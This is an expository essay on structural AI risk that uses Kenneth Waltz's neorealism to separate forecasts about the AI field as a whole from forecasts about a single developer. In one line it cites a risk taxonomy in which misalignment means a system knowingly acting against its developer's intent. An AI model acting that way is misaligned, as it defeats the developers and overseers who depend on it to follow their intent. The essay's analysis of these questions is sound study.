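# What Structural AI Risk Claims Predict About Outcomes and About Particular Actors

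## Structural AI risk and the two things a theory can explain

Structural AI risk is the danger that competition and incentives around artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to harm even when no single developer or government is careless or malicious. Claims about it usually concern a whole group of companies or states, but people who hear them often want to know what one company or government will do.

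A handful of companies, the frontier developers, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and they compete with one another. We can ask two questions about this situation. The first is whether competition will lower the effort that the field as a whole puts into safety. The second is whether one of those companies, say OpenAI, will release its next model before its own safety staff think it is ready.

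An answer to the question about the field may not answer the question about OpenAI. Suppose ten developers spend the same amount on safety, and competition then cuts the total by a fifth. Every developer may have cut its spending by a fifth, or two may have stopped safety work altogether while the other eight carried on as before. Someone who correctly forecast the fall in the total would not know which of these had happened, let alone which two companies had stopped. It is also hard to infer what the field is doing from what one company does. For example, a company holding a model back for six months is weak evidence about whether the field is becoming more careful, since its rivals may use that time to catch up.

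People make both sorts of claim about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on consultations with 272 experts about a long list of risks. One is competition, in which developers or states in an AI "race" become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. That entry doesn't single out any developer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is about two particular companies. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow for more security work. The employees are unnamed and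 the spokespeople have a reputation to protect, so it would be rash to forecast either company's next release from their words. Forecasting it from the companies' rivalry alone would be just as rash, because they were rivals both when Anthropic delayed the training and when the employees voiced their fears.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural AI risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's (2019) Lawfare article *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. People who worry about accidents try to make systems more robust and easier to understand. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a bomb.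 People who worry about misuse usually propose keeping dangerous tools away from those who would misuse them, for instance by reviewing research before publication.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division between accidents and misuse was useful but too narrow. People who look for one or the other tend to stop at the last cause, the system that failed or the person who abused it, and to propose remedies that address only that cause. Their counterexample is the European railway network of 1914. On one prominent reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war that few of them had sought. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example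 only needs to be possible to show that the two categories leave something out.

The misuse and accident perspectives leave out structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this term for the environment and incentives that people face, in contrast with agency, the conduct of a single person or organisation. An analyst concerned with misuse asks how to change a malicious individual's motives or access, and one concerned with accidents asks how to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Both focus on one agent whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations one agent's better behaviour would have left the risk about the same.

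Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), who credit them with the idea, explain in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that many different people might set off the slide, so anyone who wanted to prevent it by watching people would have to stop all of them. The comparison also fits the two questions about AI companies rather well. A mountain guide who has measured the slope and the snow can say that the place is dangerous this week, but cannot tell from those measurements which skier will start the slide, if one does.

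On this account, AI can change the structure of a situation, and the structure can also change what people decide to do with AI.

Nuclear deterrence is the main example of AI changing structure. Deterrence holds as long as each side could still strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to collect and sift data on the locations of submarines and missile launchers, a state might doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. In a crisis, even a purely defensive government would then feel pressure to escalate before it lost those forces. The resulting war might involve no AI systems, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this scenario illustrative and do not vouch for it. They see a similar mechanism in cyber operations, where AI may help attackers more than defenders and so reward whoever breaks into the other side's networks first. They also say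 AI may produce monopolies by favouring very large firms.

Existing structural pressures can change decisions about AI and lead to harm that looks at first like a plain accident. The two authors trace a fatal Uber self-driving crash in 2018 partly to market and career pressures. For a military example, they cite Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage. Work knew about the risk of accidents, but a slower and safer weapon might lose.

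Legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve such pressures within a country by binding all competitors to the same rule, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that no overarching authority exists to do this between countries.

Researchers have since included the term in their lists of AI risks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, distinguish misuse, misalignment (a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks, which are harms from the interaction of many parties where no single one is at fault. They then set structural risks aside because, they argue, a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, uses the same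 four categories and concludes that the structural risks of such systems are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps the two directions of influence and adds feedback loops between them. One of Kilian's cases is very close to the question about early release, in which an unnamed competitor in an economic or geopolitical race releases an unsafe model before anyone has thoroughly tested it.

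Clarke and Whittlestone see structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. They warn against treating structural risks as a separate category, although these lists can give that impression. In their view, it makes sense to ask how far structural causes contribute to a given danger, but little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their four areas overlap. A claim is therefore structural because of the kind of cause it gives, and it can be about a crash, a war or a careless product launch.

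### States without a world government

Political scientists had been arguing about causes of this kind for decades. In 1979 Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, published *Theory of International Politics*, which set out the theory now called neorealism, or structural realism. Mearsheimer (2009), a fellow realist who disagrees with Waltz on important points, summarizes it briefly in *Reckless States and Realism*. The theory assumes first that states are the main actors in world politics, with no higher authority above them, and second that their primary motive is to survive. Scholars in this field call the lack of a higher authority anarchy, but they don't mean disorder by it.

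It follows that states must care about relative power. A government under attack has no police to call, so its safety depends on how strong it is compared with potential attackers. An army of 300,000 is ample if the neighbouring state has 100,000 soldiers, but worryingly small if it has two million. For the same reason, Waltz held that states care first about keeping their position and only second about gaining as much power as possible.

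In this theory, states typically respond to a stronger rival by balancing. A threatened state can build up its own forces (internal balancing) or join with other threatened states against the stronger one (external balancing). It can instead bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger state and letting it take most of the gains. Waltz thought this unwise because it makes the strong partner more dangerous. Since states tend to resist whoever becomes too powerful, they form balances of power again and again, "whether or not they wish to", in a phrase of Waltz's that Mearsheimer quotes. Each state might prefer to be far stronger than all the others, but when several pursue this and check one another, they produce a balance that none of them wanted.

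A result of this sort is a system outcome, meaning that the interaction of many actors produces it. An actor is a single decision-maker treated as a unit, such as a state, a government or a company. Structure means the features of a situation that constrain every actor in it, such as who the rivals are and how strong each of them is. For Waltz, the most important features are the absence of a world government and the distribution of power among states. Structure in this sense excludes a state's internal features, such as its constitution or ruling party. The United States and the Soviet Union of the 1950s differed in nearly everything internal, but they were similarly placed actors because they had roughly the same rank and each was the other's chief rival.

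Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who do not mention Waltz, draw the line between structure and actor less strictly than he does. They count even career pressures inside a single firm as structural, while Waltz's definition would place those inside the actor. The difference matters for forecasts because pressure from rivals falls on every developer in a similar position, whereas a tense relationship between one company's engineers and its chief executive may exist nowhere else.

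For Waltz, foreign policy is what one government decides. A government with a stronger neighbour may raise taxes to pay for a larger army, look for an ally, offer concessions or put off the decision until after an election. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) calls foreign policies "governmental products" and assigns them to a different theory from neorealism, arguing that outside pressure seldom overrides a state's internal disposition. Neorealism explains why similarly placed states behave similarly despite their internal differences, while a theory of foreign policy would explain why they behave differently. This wording is somewhat imprecise, because similar behaviour by several states is not quite the same as an outcome of their interaction, and Waltz's critics have used that imprecision against him.

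### Outcomes and choices

Waltz's distinction also applies to actors other than states. A theory of outcomes explains why certain results recur in a system even as its actors change. For example, a two-lane commuter bridge fed by a four-lane road jams at eight every weekday morning. The width of the bridge and the time offices open explain the jam, and they would explain it just as well if all the drivers were different.

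A theory of actor choice explains why a particular actor did one thing and not another. One of the regular drivers leaves home at half past six and misses the jam. Explaining that choice requires knowing something about the driver, perhaps that a child has swimming practice before school. The traffic is part of the explanation, since the driver would not leave so early if the bridge were empty, but every other driver faces the same traffic and most of them leave at half past seven. When the actor is a state, a theory of actor choice is a theory of foreign policy.

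The claim that competition lowers safety effort across the AI field is about an overall outcome, like the jam. An explanation of why Anthropic delayed training a particular model is about one actor, like the early riser, and might have to include the company's leadership, finances or internal test results. Someone could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

AI developers differ from states because a government can impose a rule on a company and its domestic competitors at once, and no one can do that to the United States and China. Waltz's conclusions about balancing may therefore not apply to the AI industry. Even if none of those conclusions apply, the distinction between the two kinds of theory could still be useful there.

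A legislator considering a safety rule for all developers needs to know how competition affects the field. An employee deciding whether to stay at a company, or a safety institute choosing which company's model to examine first, needs a forecast about a particular actor. Published claims about structural risk are mostly about the field as a whole. If competition does push the whole field towards less safety, what, if anything, can we conclude about the next decision of a particular developer or government?

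## Waltz's case for keeping outcomes and policies apart

Waltz argued that knowing about a pressure on the whole system of states helps us predict one government's next decision, but usually only a little. In his 1996 article "Horses for Courses", the political scientist Colin Elman asked why neorealists should not also have a theory of foreign policy. Waltz replied that his own theory would do badly if used that way. He accepted that it answers some questions about foreign policy, though usually without much precision. Elman, James Fearon and Mearsheimer have all disputed his division between explaining outcomes and explaining policies. Waltz gave his reasons for it in *Theory of International Politics* and restated them several times over the next two decades.

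### Results that recur while their causes change

Waltz begins with the fact that some outcomes recur, and war is the plainest example. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz points out that states with very different economies, customs and ideologies have all fought wars, as have tribes, empires and street gangs. Historians can usually explain a given war, but their explanations vary and sometimes cite opposite causes. Many blame the First World War on two closely matched alliances, and many blame the Second on the failure of some states to combine against an alliance that had already upset the balance. If matched and unmatched alliances both lead to war, neither can explain why wars keep happening.

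The whole argument has five steps:

1. Certain results, such as wars and balances of power, recur over centuries while the states and leaders change.
2. The internal features of these states vary a great deal, and the results do not vary along with them.
3. A feature that varies while the result stays the same cannot by itself explain why the result recurs.
4. Part of the explanation must therefore lie in something the states share, and what they share is their situation, meaning anarchy and rivals who may be dangerous.
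5. A shared situation cannot explain why similarly placed states sometimes behave differently, so that is left to a theory of foreign policy.

A shared situation can lead states into war even when none of them wants it. Suppose a government buys fifty tanks to guard its border. Its neighbour can't be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys sixty. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry and buys more. Scholars call this the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer tend to make another less safe. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the previous generation, blamed such struggles largely on a human desire for power. Waltz grants that some states may have that desire, but argues that fierce competition would arise even if every state wanted only to be safe.

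This doesn't quite prove that the cause lies outside states. All states have human rulers, and a failing common to all rulers could explain the recurrence of war about as well as a common situation could. Waltz's argument shows only that we can explain it without assuming such a failing. Human nature and the lack of a world government have also both been present throughout, so neither can explain why some periods have had more wars than others. To explain the difference, Waltz turns to the number of great powers, which does change. He thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, since each of the two knows exactly whom it has to watch.

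In *Interview with Ken Waltz* (Halliday and Rosenberg, 1998), Rosenberg raised a more serious objection, that domestic and international politics look separate only if we study a single period. Across different ages, he argued, international systems differ along with the societies in them. For example, it is hard to explain the dynastic diplomacy of medieval Europe without knowing something about feudalism. Waltz replied that he could not see how to explain anything in international politics without some knowledge of domestic affairs, but added that medieval rulers, including Pope Innocent III, had played balance-of-power politics too. Rosenberg seems to be right about comparisons across many centuries, but his objection has less force against a claim about one period, in which the actors are all of much the same kind.

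Waltz also thought that a state's internal politics mattered. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) blames the First World War partly on domestic politics in Germany, where the government gave in to interest groups and followed policies that were bound to frighten both Britain and Russia. In the interview with Halliday and Rosenberg, he named some of these groups, including the navy, the steel industry and the landowners who wanted a tariff on grain. A government with the same neighbours but without those lobbies might have alarmed only one of the two countries. His 1967 book, *Foreign Policy and Democratic Politics*, tried to explain why the United States and Britain performed differently in foreign affairs. He thought that this was a different task from explaining why wars recur.

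### Selection and socialization

A situation can't make decisions, so Waltz needed to say how it affects the governments that do. The 1979 book describes two mechanisms.

One is selection, in which states that ignore the pressures on them tend to lose wars, territory or independence, and those that respond well tend to keep their position. Waltz's example in the interview with Halliday and Rosenberg is Mussolini, who allied Italy with a much stronger neighbour, Hitler's Germany, although Machiavelli had warned weak states against such alliances. Mussolini did not believe that Britain and France would stand up to Hitler or come to terms with the Soviet Union, and he suffered for the mistake. Waltz holds that states are free to disregard the pressures of power politics as long as they are ready to accept the consequences, which for some that neglected their security have included invasion and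 dismemberment.

The other mechanism is socialization, in which states pick up the habits of the states around them and copy whatever has worked. Waltz's example in the 1979 book is the early Bolsheviks, who at first rejected ordinary diplomacy. Trotsky expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations as foreign minister and then close the ministry. But Soviet Russia was weak and needed deals with other countries, and in 1922 Lenin sent a well-tailored foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, to a conference in Genoa with advice to avoid big words. Chicherin came away with an agreement with Germany, an ideological enemy that was also isolated. The Bolsheviks had begun to behave like other governments while keeping their beliefs about capitalism.

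Neither mechanism requires every actor to be rational. Under selection, a government that chose the right policy by luck or for a silly reason benefits as much as one that worked it out. A government that copies others has to notice who is doing well, but it doesn't have to understand why. Waltz told Halliday and Rosenberg that statesmen can produce a balance of power without having any sense of it. They react to their immediate situation, and they suffer if they react inappropriately. He noted that even Machiavelli had no idea of the balance of power as something that recurs. The assumption that states want to survive also allows exceptions. In the 1979 book, Waltz accepts that no state always acts only to survive, and that some may prefer to merge with another state.

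But selection is much weaker among states than among firms. Waltz admitted in the same book that many firms die but few states do, and said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. If badly run states usually survive, then states must conform mainly because they copy others and fear losses, and a government can go years without copying others or acting on that fear.

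Both mechanisms also take time. Germany and Austria-Hungary formed an alliance in 1879. On Waltz's theory, the states it threatened should have combined against it, and France and Russia eventually did. The French chief of staff reasoned that the two countries would roughly match the German-Austrian alliance together but be dominated by it if they stayed apart. Yet, as Waltz pointed out to Halliday and Rosenberg, they did not formally ally until 1894. An observer in 1880 who understood the theory perfectly could have expected such an alliance and still been wrong about French policy every year for more than a decade. Waltz acknowledges that his theory is better for predicting what will happen than when, because the timing depends on how governments respond to pressure.

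The same limit applies to any argument from selection. Suppose restaurants with bad food close within two years. Then most of a city's older restaurants will be decent, but a diner who knows only this cannot tell whether one that opened last week is any good.

### Many firms and few firms

Waltz borrowed much of his theory from economics, and he was most precise about how much he thought structure could explain when he compared states to firms. In that comparison, how much structure can explain depends on the number of firms.

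In a market where thousands of farmers sell the same wheat at $6 a bushel, a farmer who asks for $6.10 sells nothing, because buyers can go elsewhere. The farmer has no reason to accept $5.90 either, since the whole crop can be sold at $6. The farmer can decide only how much to grow, and makes the most money by growing wheat until one more bushel would cost $6 to produce (economists write this as price = marginal cost). Anyone who knows the price and the farm's costs can therefore work out how much a profit-seeking farmer will grow, without knowing anything else about the farmer.

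Economists call this perfect competition. Their model assumes that people are rational, but Waltz notes that in a competitive market those who are not also go out of business. A farmer who keeps growing wheat at a loss will eventually go bankrupt. In Waltz's example, if someone invents a better mousetrap, the other mouse catchers all adopt it. The market determines what firms do so tightly that a theory of the market is already a theory of each firm's choices. This makes a separate theory of the firm, meaning an account of how companies are organised and make decisions, superfluous.

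Now suppose that only two airlines fly between a pair of cities. Carrying one more passenger costs $100, and an airline with no competitor would charge $300. The fare may fall to nearly $100 if the two airlines undercut each other at every chance, or stay close to $300 if each holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. An economist who knows the costs, the demand and the number of airlines can say that the fare will probably end up between those figures. To say whether one of the airlines will cut its fare on Monday, the economist would also want to know how much cash it has, whether its chief executive earns a bonus for market share, and what its managers expect the other airline to do.

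A market with a few large firms is an oligopoly. Waltz credits Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson, in separate books published in 1933, with showing that neither the firms' behaviour nor the market's outcome is determinate in such a market. The market still constrains the firms, but each is big enough to influence prices and manoeuvre against its competitors. Waltz writes that one can say a good deal about how they will behave and fare, "but nothing for sure". Economists therefore need a theory of the firm to study oligopoly. Waltz says that his own theory draws on oligopoly and not on perfect competition, which makes sense because great powers are few and each can change the situation that the others face.

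The comparison with oligopoly leaves room for separate theories of foreign policy, but it also makes the overall outcome less certain, just as the two airlines' fare could settle almost anywhere between $100 and $300. Waltz seems to have accepted this. Bradshaw, in *Have Waltz's Critics Misunderstood His Theory of International Politics?*, quotes a 1986 sentence in which Waltz wrote that structures do not determine "behaviours and outcomes". In his article on the origins of war, Waltz likewise expects systems to produce outcomes within a certain range. Anyone who applies his reasoning to frontier AI, another field with only a few large competitors, should therefore expect a range of possible results for the field as well as uncertainty about each company.

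### How hard the situation has to press

In 2000 Waltz wrote, "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states." He had stated this limit on his theory more exactly in his reply to Elman. There he wrote that a theory of international politics can explain what a state does only when external pressures dominate its internal disposition, "which seldom happens", and that in other cases the theory is not enough on its own.

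Strong pressure from abroad did not determine British policy on rearmament in the 1930s. Nazi Germany was becoming more dangerous, and a theory that assumes states seek to survive would predict that Britain would arm. But Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, later said that his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament in 1935. Waltz cites this as an example of a democratic government responding to pressures at home when it should have been responding to those abroad.

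External pressure had a stronger effect in July 1914. On Waltz's account, Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. He contrasts this with the 1956 Suez crisis, when Britain and France attacked Egypt against the wishes of the United States. The United States openly opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on one of them. It could risk a quarrel because they depended on American protection far more than it depended on theirs. Germany did not have this freedom in 1914 because its ally was roughly as powerful as it was.

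The Cold War is Waltz's best example of rivals whose position made them behave alike. The United States and the Soviet Union both had isolationist traditions, little experience of great-power diplomacy and a reputation for acting on impulse. Yet Waltz finds that both were cautious and flexible in crucial cases, and he attributes this largely to each facing one overwhelming rival.

Outside pressure is weakest on a state that is stronger than all the others. According to Waltz, such a state can decide for itself whether to adapt to its situation, with little to fear in the short run. A constant threat keeps a country's policy constant, and when the threat disappears the policy can become "capricious". He thinks this happened to the United States after the Soviet collapse, and he uses it to explain why realists wrongly expected NATO to break up. He also cites Bosnia, where the United States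 did little about the killing for a long time. It acted after Senator Robert Dole moved to make Bosnia an issue in the coming presidential election. Waltz concludes that domestic pressure and national ambition produced the policy, since American security was not at stake.

By Waltz's reasoning, structure is least useful for predicting what the most powerful actor will do next, which is usually the move people most want to predict. That actor's freedom from structural constraints may not last. Waltz expected other states to build up their strength against the United States in time, and thought that American efforts to stay on top would speed this up.

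It is also hard to tell in advance whether the pressure on a state is strong enough to overcome its internal disposition, because the theory describes the pressure but leaves out the disposition. In 1935 an analyst could have counted German aircraft accurately and still got British policy wrong without knowing the mood of British voters. Waltz was sometimes bolder than his condition seems to allow, as when he forecast that Japan would become a nuclear power. His "seldom" may be too strong for decisions on which a state's survival plainly depends, because most of his examples of strong pressure are of that kind. But governments make few such decisions, and they can disagree about which ones they are.

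### Why Waltz would not add more variables

Because domestic politics so often decides what a state does, many scholars have tried to add it to Waltz's theory. In *Analyticism*, Jackson describes most of the debate over Waltz's book as an effort to undo what Waltz had done, by adding leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and other factors until the theory could predict what particular states would do.

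Waltz thought these scholars were confusing a theory with an analysis. A theory is a statement of how a few selected factors are connected. An analysis is an attempt to understand a real case, such as why a government signed a treaty, and can include whatever the analyst finds useful. Waltz insisted that no realist had ever wanted to keep domestic factors out of the analysis of foreign policy, and denied only that they belong in a theory of international politics. He also denied that anyone can make a prediction from a theory alone. A forecaster has to use the theory as a tool, together with a lot of information that is not in it and "a lot of good judgment".

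Waltz told Halliday and Rosenberg that theories mainly leave things out, in the natural sciences as much as in politics. Newton's law of gravity applies to apples in any century, though it contains no history of apples. To apply it to a particular apple, someone has to add facts such as the height of the branch and whether a gust of wind is blowing.

Elman had discussed several ways to get better predictions out of neorealism. One was to sharpen its concepts, as Stephen Walt had done by proposing that states balance against threats and not simply against power. Waltz objected that a threat depends partly on what a particular state intends, so Walt's proposal brings in facts about the inside of states and makes a different theory. Another way was to add a few domestic variables. Waltz objected that a theory "is not a collection of variables", and that whoever adds a factor has to show how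 it fits with the rest. The usual complaint that extra variables make a theory less simple didn't worry him, because he cared about how much a theory explains.

We could add public opinion as a second factor to the claim that states arm themselves when a rival grows stronger. We would then attribute Britain's delay in rearming in 1935 to public opinion and its later rearmament to the German threat. The enlarged theory fits both events, but it would have fitted them in the opposite order too. It becomes stronger only if we can say beforehand how great a threat it takes to overcome a given level of public reluctance, and such a rule is much harder to find than another variable.

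Halliday pressed Waltz on whether a single theory might cover domestic politics, international politics and their effects on each other, and suggested that Kant, Machiavelli and Marx had all combined them. Waltz replied that they had done so as interpreters of politics, not in a theory. He told Halliday and Rosenberg that he saw no logical reason why such a theory could not exist, but he had thought about it a lot without working out how to construct one, and he knew of nobody else who had worked it out. Until someone does, Waltz recommends following the economists, who manage quite well with separate theories for markets and firms.

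A forecaster can still use domestic variables, because Waltz objects only to putting them into the theory and accepts their use in an analysis. A British official in 1935 who wanted to know whether the government would rearm could have started from the growth of German power, which made rearmament likely sooner or later, and then looked at election results, the Treasury's view of the cost and Baldwin's own habits. The official might well have had no general rule for weighing these factors against each other, and would then have had to judge the case on its details.

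## The objection that a theory of outcomes is already a theory of choices

The official who started from German power and ended with Baldwin's habits was using neorealism to forecast one government's policy. Elman thought scholars should do this openly. In "Horses for Courses", he argued that they can draw predictions about foreign policy from neorealist theories. Mearsheimer quotes his statement that "there is no problem" with such predictions insofar as the number of inaccurate ones "does not grow too large".

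Elman also pointed out that Waltz makes some predictions of this kind himself. Mearsheimer agrees, and cites a passage in the 1979 book where Waltz expects states "to behave in ways that result in balances forming". Elsewhere in the book, Waltz calls the behaviour of states and statesmen indeterminate. He can hold both views if he means only that structure does not fully determine behaviour, but then his theory does imply something about what states will do.

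Elman discussed three ways of getting foreign policy predictions out of neorealism, and Waltz rejected them all in his 1996 reply.

One option is to sharpen the theory's concepts while still ignoring domestic politics. Walt did this by replacing power with threat, and Elman also wanted neorealists to say clearly whether states seek to expand or only to defend themselves. Waltz answered that theories are always underspecified, even in the natural sciences, and that researchers supply the detail when they test or apply them. He also objected to including motives, for the same reason he objected to Walt's use of threat.

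Another option is to leave the theory as it is and accept that its predictions will only probably be right, since domestic factors will sometimes make them wrong. According to Elman, some neorealists admit that such factors matter but refuse to include them in their analysis. Elman counted Waltz among them, but Waltz said that this must be a class "with no members", because no realist would leave domestic factors out of an analysis. His reply doesn't really answer the proposal. A doctor who knows only that a patient smokes can still say that the patient has a raised risk of lung cancer, even though a full examination would cover much more.

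The remaining way is to add a few domestic variables. Waltz rejected this because nobody had shown how they would fit with the rest of the theory. Elman worried that the result might no longer be neorealism, or that it might be what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a regressive problem shift, roughly a patch that protects a theory from awkward facts without predicting anything new. Waltz replied that he wanted to develop theory, not to conform to Lakatos's ideas about research.

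So Waltz has a good answer to people who want to rebuild his theory, but a weaker one to people who only want to make rough forecasts with it. For them, the harder problem is deciding what counts as a small number of errors. France and Russia, for example, formed an alliance in 1894, fifteen years after Germany and Austria-Hungary formed theirs. A neorealist who forecast the Franco-Russian alliance every year from 1880 until it formed would have made fourteen errors, while someone with no theory who forecast no alliance every year would have made one. But the neorealist would have done much better if asked whether the alliance would exist by 1900.

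Forecasters can also avoid errors by making vague predictions. In *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995), an exchange of letters with the historian Paul Schroeder, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman note that a threatened state may accommodate its rival, build up its own forces, form an alliance or start a preventive war, and that all four are consistent with neorealism. A forecaster who counted any of these responses as a success would rarely be wrong, but the predictions would be of very little use to a diplomat.

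It is also hard to tell whether the errors come from the theory or the forecaster. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) holds that a neorealist forecaster's skill is little evidence of whether neorealism is true. That fits Waltz's remark that a forecaster needs good judgment as well as a theory. A bad forecast may be due to either. A fairer version of Elman's test would compare how well people forecast a government's policy when they take structure into account and when they ignore it.

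### A tendency needs someone to act on it

James Fearon, another American political scientist, took up the dispute in a 1998 review article on domestic politics and theories of international relations. In what he calls the core sense, a theory of foreign policy is one that explains what individual states do in their dealings with others. Neorealism is a theory of foreign policy in this sense if it has any bearing on whether a threatened state will arm or look for allies. Fearon thought that Waltz could deny this only by using the term more narrowly, and found five narrower senses in Waltz's writing. They are easier to tell apart when applied to Britain in the 1930s:

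| What the theory would explain | Question about Britain | What neorealism offers |
|---|---|---|
| What states do (the core sense) | Was Britain likely to arm as Germany grew stronger? | Yes, sooner or later |
| The internal process behind a policy | How did ministers and the Treasury agree on a defence budget? | Nothing |
| A state's goals | Why did Britain want to keep its empire? | Only the assumed wish to survive |
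| Particular moves | Why did Baldwin not call for rearmament in 1935? | Very little |
| Deliberate choice | What did ministers intend when they finally armed? | Nothing, since states can balance without meaning to |
| Differences between similarly placed states | Why did Britain and France arm at different speeds? | Nothing |

Waltz is right that neorealism does badly on every row except the top one. His 1996 article relies mainly on the bottom row. A theory that makes the same forecast for all such states cannot explain the differences between them, but the forecast may still be correct for most of them, which is enough for the core sense.

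Fearon's main argument is that a general tendency cannot hold if no state ever acts in line with it. If states tend to balance against stronger rivals, then some states must actually do so, and a state that faces a stronger rival must, on average, be more likely to balance than one that doesn't. This is a claim about individual states, though only a probabilistic one.

Suppose that five states have a much stronger neighbour, and that any three of them together could hold it back. If each joins a coalition with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, a large enough coalition forms about 68% of the time. If instead two of the five never join and the other three each join with a probability of 88%, the coalition still forms about 68% of the time (0.88³ ≈ 0.68). If no state ever joins, it never forms, as Fearon's argument requires. A forecaster who knows only the 68% figure can therefore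 infer that some of the states are fairly likely to join, but can't tell whether a given state has a 60% chance of joining, an 88% chance or none.

Acting in line with a tendency can mean intending the outcome or only helping to produce it. Three states that each arm to dominate the other two may end up in a balance that none of them wanted. Fearon's argument still holds in this case, because each state helped to produce the balance. The forecast is then that each state will arm, whatever it hopes to gain.

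Fearon's objection has more trouble with selection. When a city's bad restaurants close, the average meal gets better even if no cook has changed a recipe. For any one bad restaurant, it follows only that it is more likely to close, which is a forecast about its survival and not about its conduct. Waltz could have defended his division between outcomes and policies in this way if states died as often as restaurants. He conceded that they do not, so most of any tendency in world politics has to come from states changing what they do. The defence may work better for an industry in which companies often fail.

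### Two definitions of a systemic theory

Scholars often call theories such as Waltz's systemic, and contrast them with theories in which domestic politics matters. Fearon showed that this contrast depends on which of two definitions they have in mind:

- **S1:** a systemic theory treats states as unitary and rational actors, each of which takes account of what the others are likely to do.
- **S2:** a systemic theory does the same, but also excludes every attribute of states except their relative power.

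Suppose two equally strong countries share a river. One wants to keep its side of the valley and the other wants both sides. Under S1, a scholar can use this difference in goals to work out how each country should treat the other, but under S2 the scholar has to treat the two countries as interchangeable. Walt's theory that states balance against threats could count as systemic under S1 but not under S2, because a threat depends partly on what a state intends. Neither definition allows for a parliament that blocks the defence budget against the government's wishes, since the state would not be acting as a unit.

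The definitions also disagree about when domestic politics matters. Under S1, it matters when it leads a state to a policy that a single rational decision-maker with the same goals would have rejected. Baldwin's fear of losing an election might be an example. Under S2, it also matters when a revolutionary government and a contented one behave differently even though they are equally strong.

Both definitions assume something about how states choose. Under S1, a scholar who specifies each state's goals, capabilities and information can often calculate what a rational state would do. The answer may be a single policy, a probability, or several equally reasonable policies, but in each case the scholar has a theory of actor choice. The same is true under S2, except that the theory gives one answer for all similarly placed states. A theory that meets either definition therefore seems to be also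 a theory of foreign policy in Fearon's core sense.

Waltz could object that he never assumed states to be rational. Mearsheimer quotes Waltz's statement that the theory "requires no assumptions of rationality", and *Kenneth Waltz is not a neorealist (and why that matters)* (2017) counts the rationalist reading of Waltz among the common misreadings. Elman and colleagues disagree in a note to the Elmans' letter. They argue that Waltz's central predictions depend on statesmen who are "sensitive to costs" and likely to respond efficiently to changing conditions, and that selection alone would not produce those predictions. They seem to be right about balancing, since a coalition can form within a few years of a threat, before selection could have removed the states that ignored it.

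### Reckless states

Mearsheimer believes that Waltz's refusal to assume rationality damages his theory more than Waltz admitted. Waltz thought that great powers often behave foolishly, and concluded that a theory of outcomes should not try to predict their policies. But outcomes in world politics result largely from what the great powers do. Mearsheimer argues that if the theory cannot predict their behaviour, it is unlikely to predict the results reliably.

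Mearsheimer illustrates this with the 1930s. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany, which allowed Hitler to conquer much of Europe. Mearsheimer expects Waltz to reply that a coalition eventually formed and defeated Germany, but he thinks this was far from assured. If Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany would still have controlled much of Europe, including France. After the invasion, Germany came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war that autumn. If it had succeeded, it would have dominated the whole continent.

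Waltz might answer that other states will always stop a bid for domination in the end. Mearsheimer cites three counterexamples from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera in which no effective coalition formed and the strongest state came to dominate: Rome, the Ch'in rulers of ancient China, and the United States in the nineteenth-century Americas.

Mearsheimer makes a similar argument about the causes of war. Waltz held that several great powers are more likely to fight than two, and Europe had several in both 1914 and 1939. But Waltz also regarded Germany's attempts to dominate Europe as foolish. On his own view, a German leader as shrewd as Bismarck would presumably have kept the peace in both years, so Germany's domestic politics would explain the wars better than the number of great powers does. This argument goes a little too far, because recklessness and structure could both have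 been necessary. A reckless government may get further against four possible opponents, each hoping that another will act, than against one that knows nobody else will.

He is more persuasive about what recklessness does to sensible states. A government that expects all its rivals to be prudent can be content with a moderately strong army. If it thinks one of them might attack without good reason, or that its allies might not help, it has an incentive to seek a much larger advantage. Mearsheimer even suggests that a preventive war against Germany in 1936 would have been better than what followed. A few reckless states can therefore make the whole system more aggressive even if the distribution of power and the lack of a world government stay the same, so the outcome we should expect depends on an assumption about how states choose.

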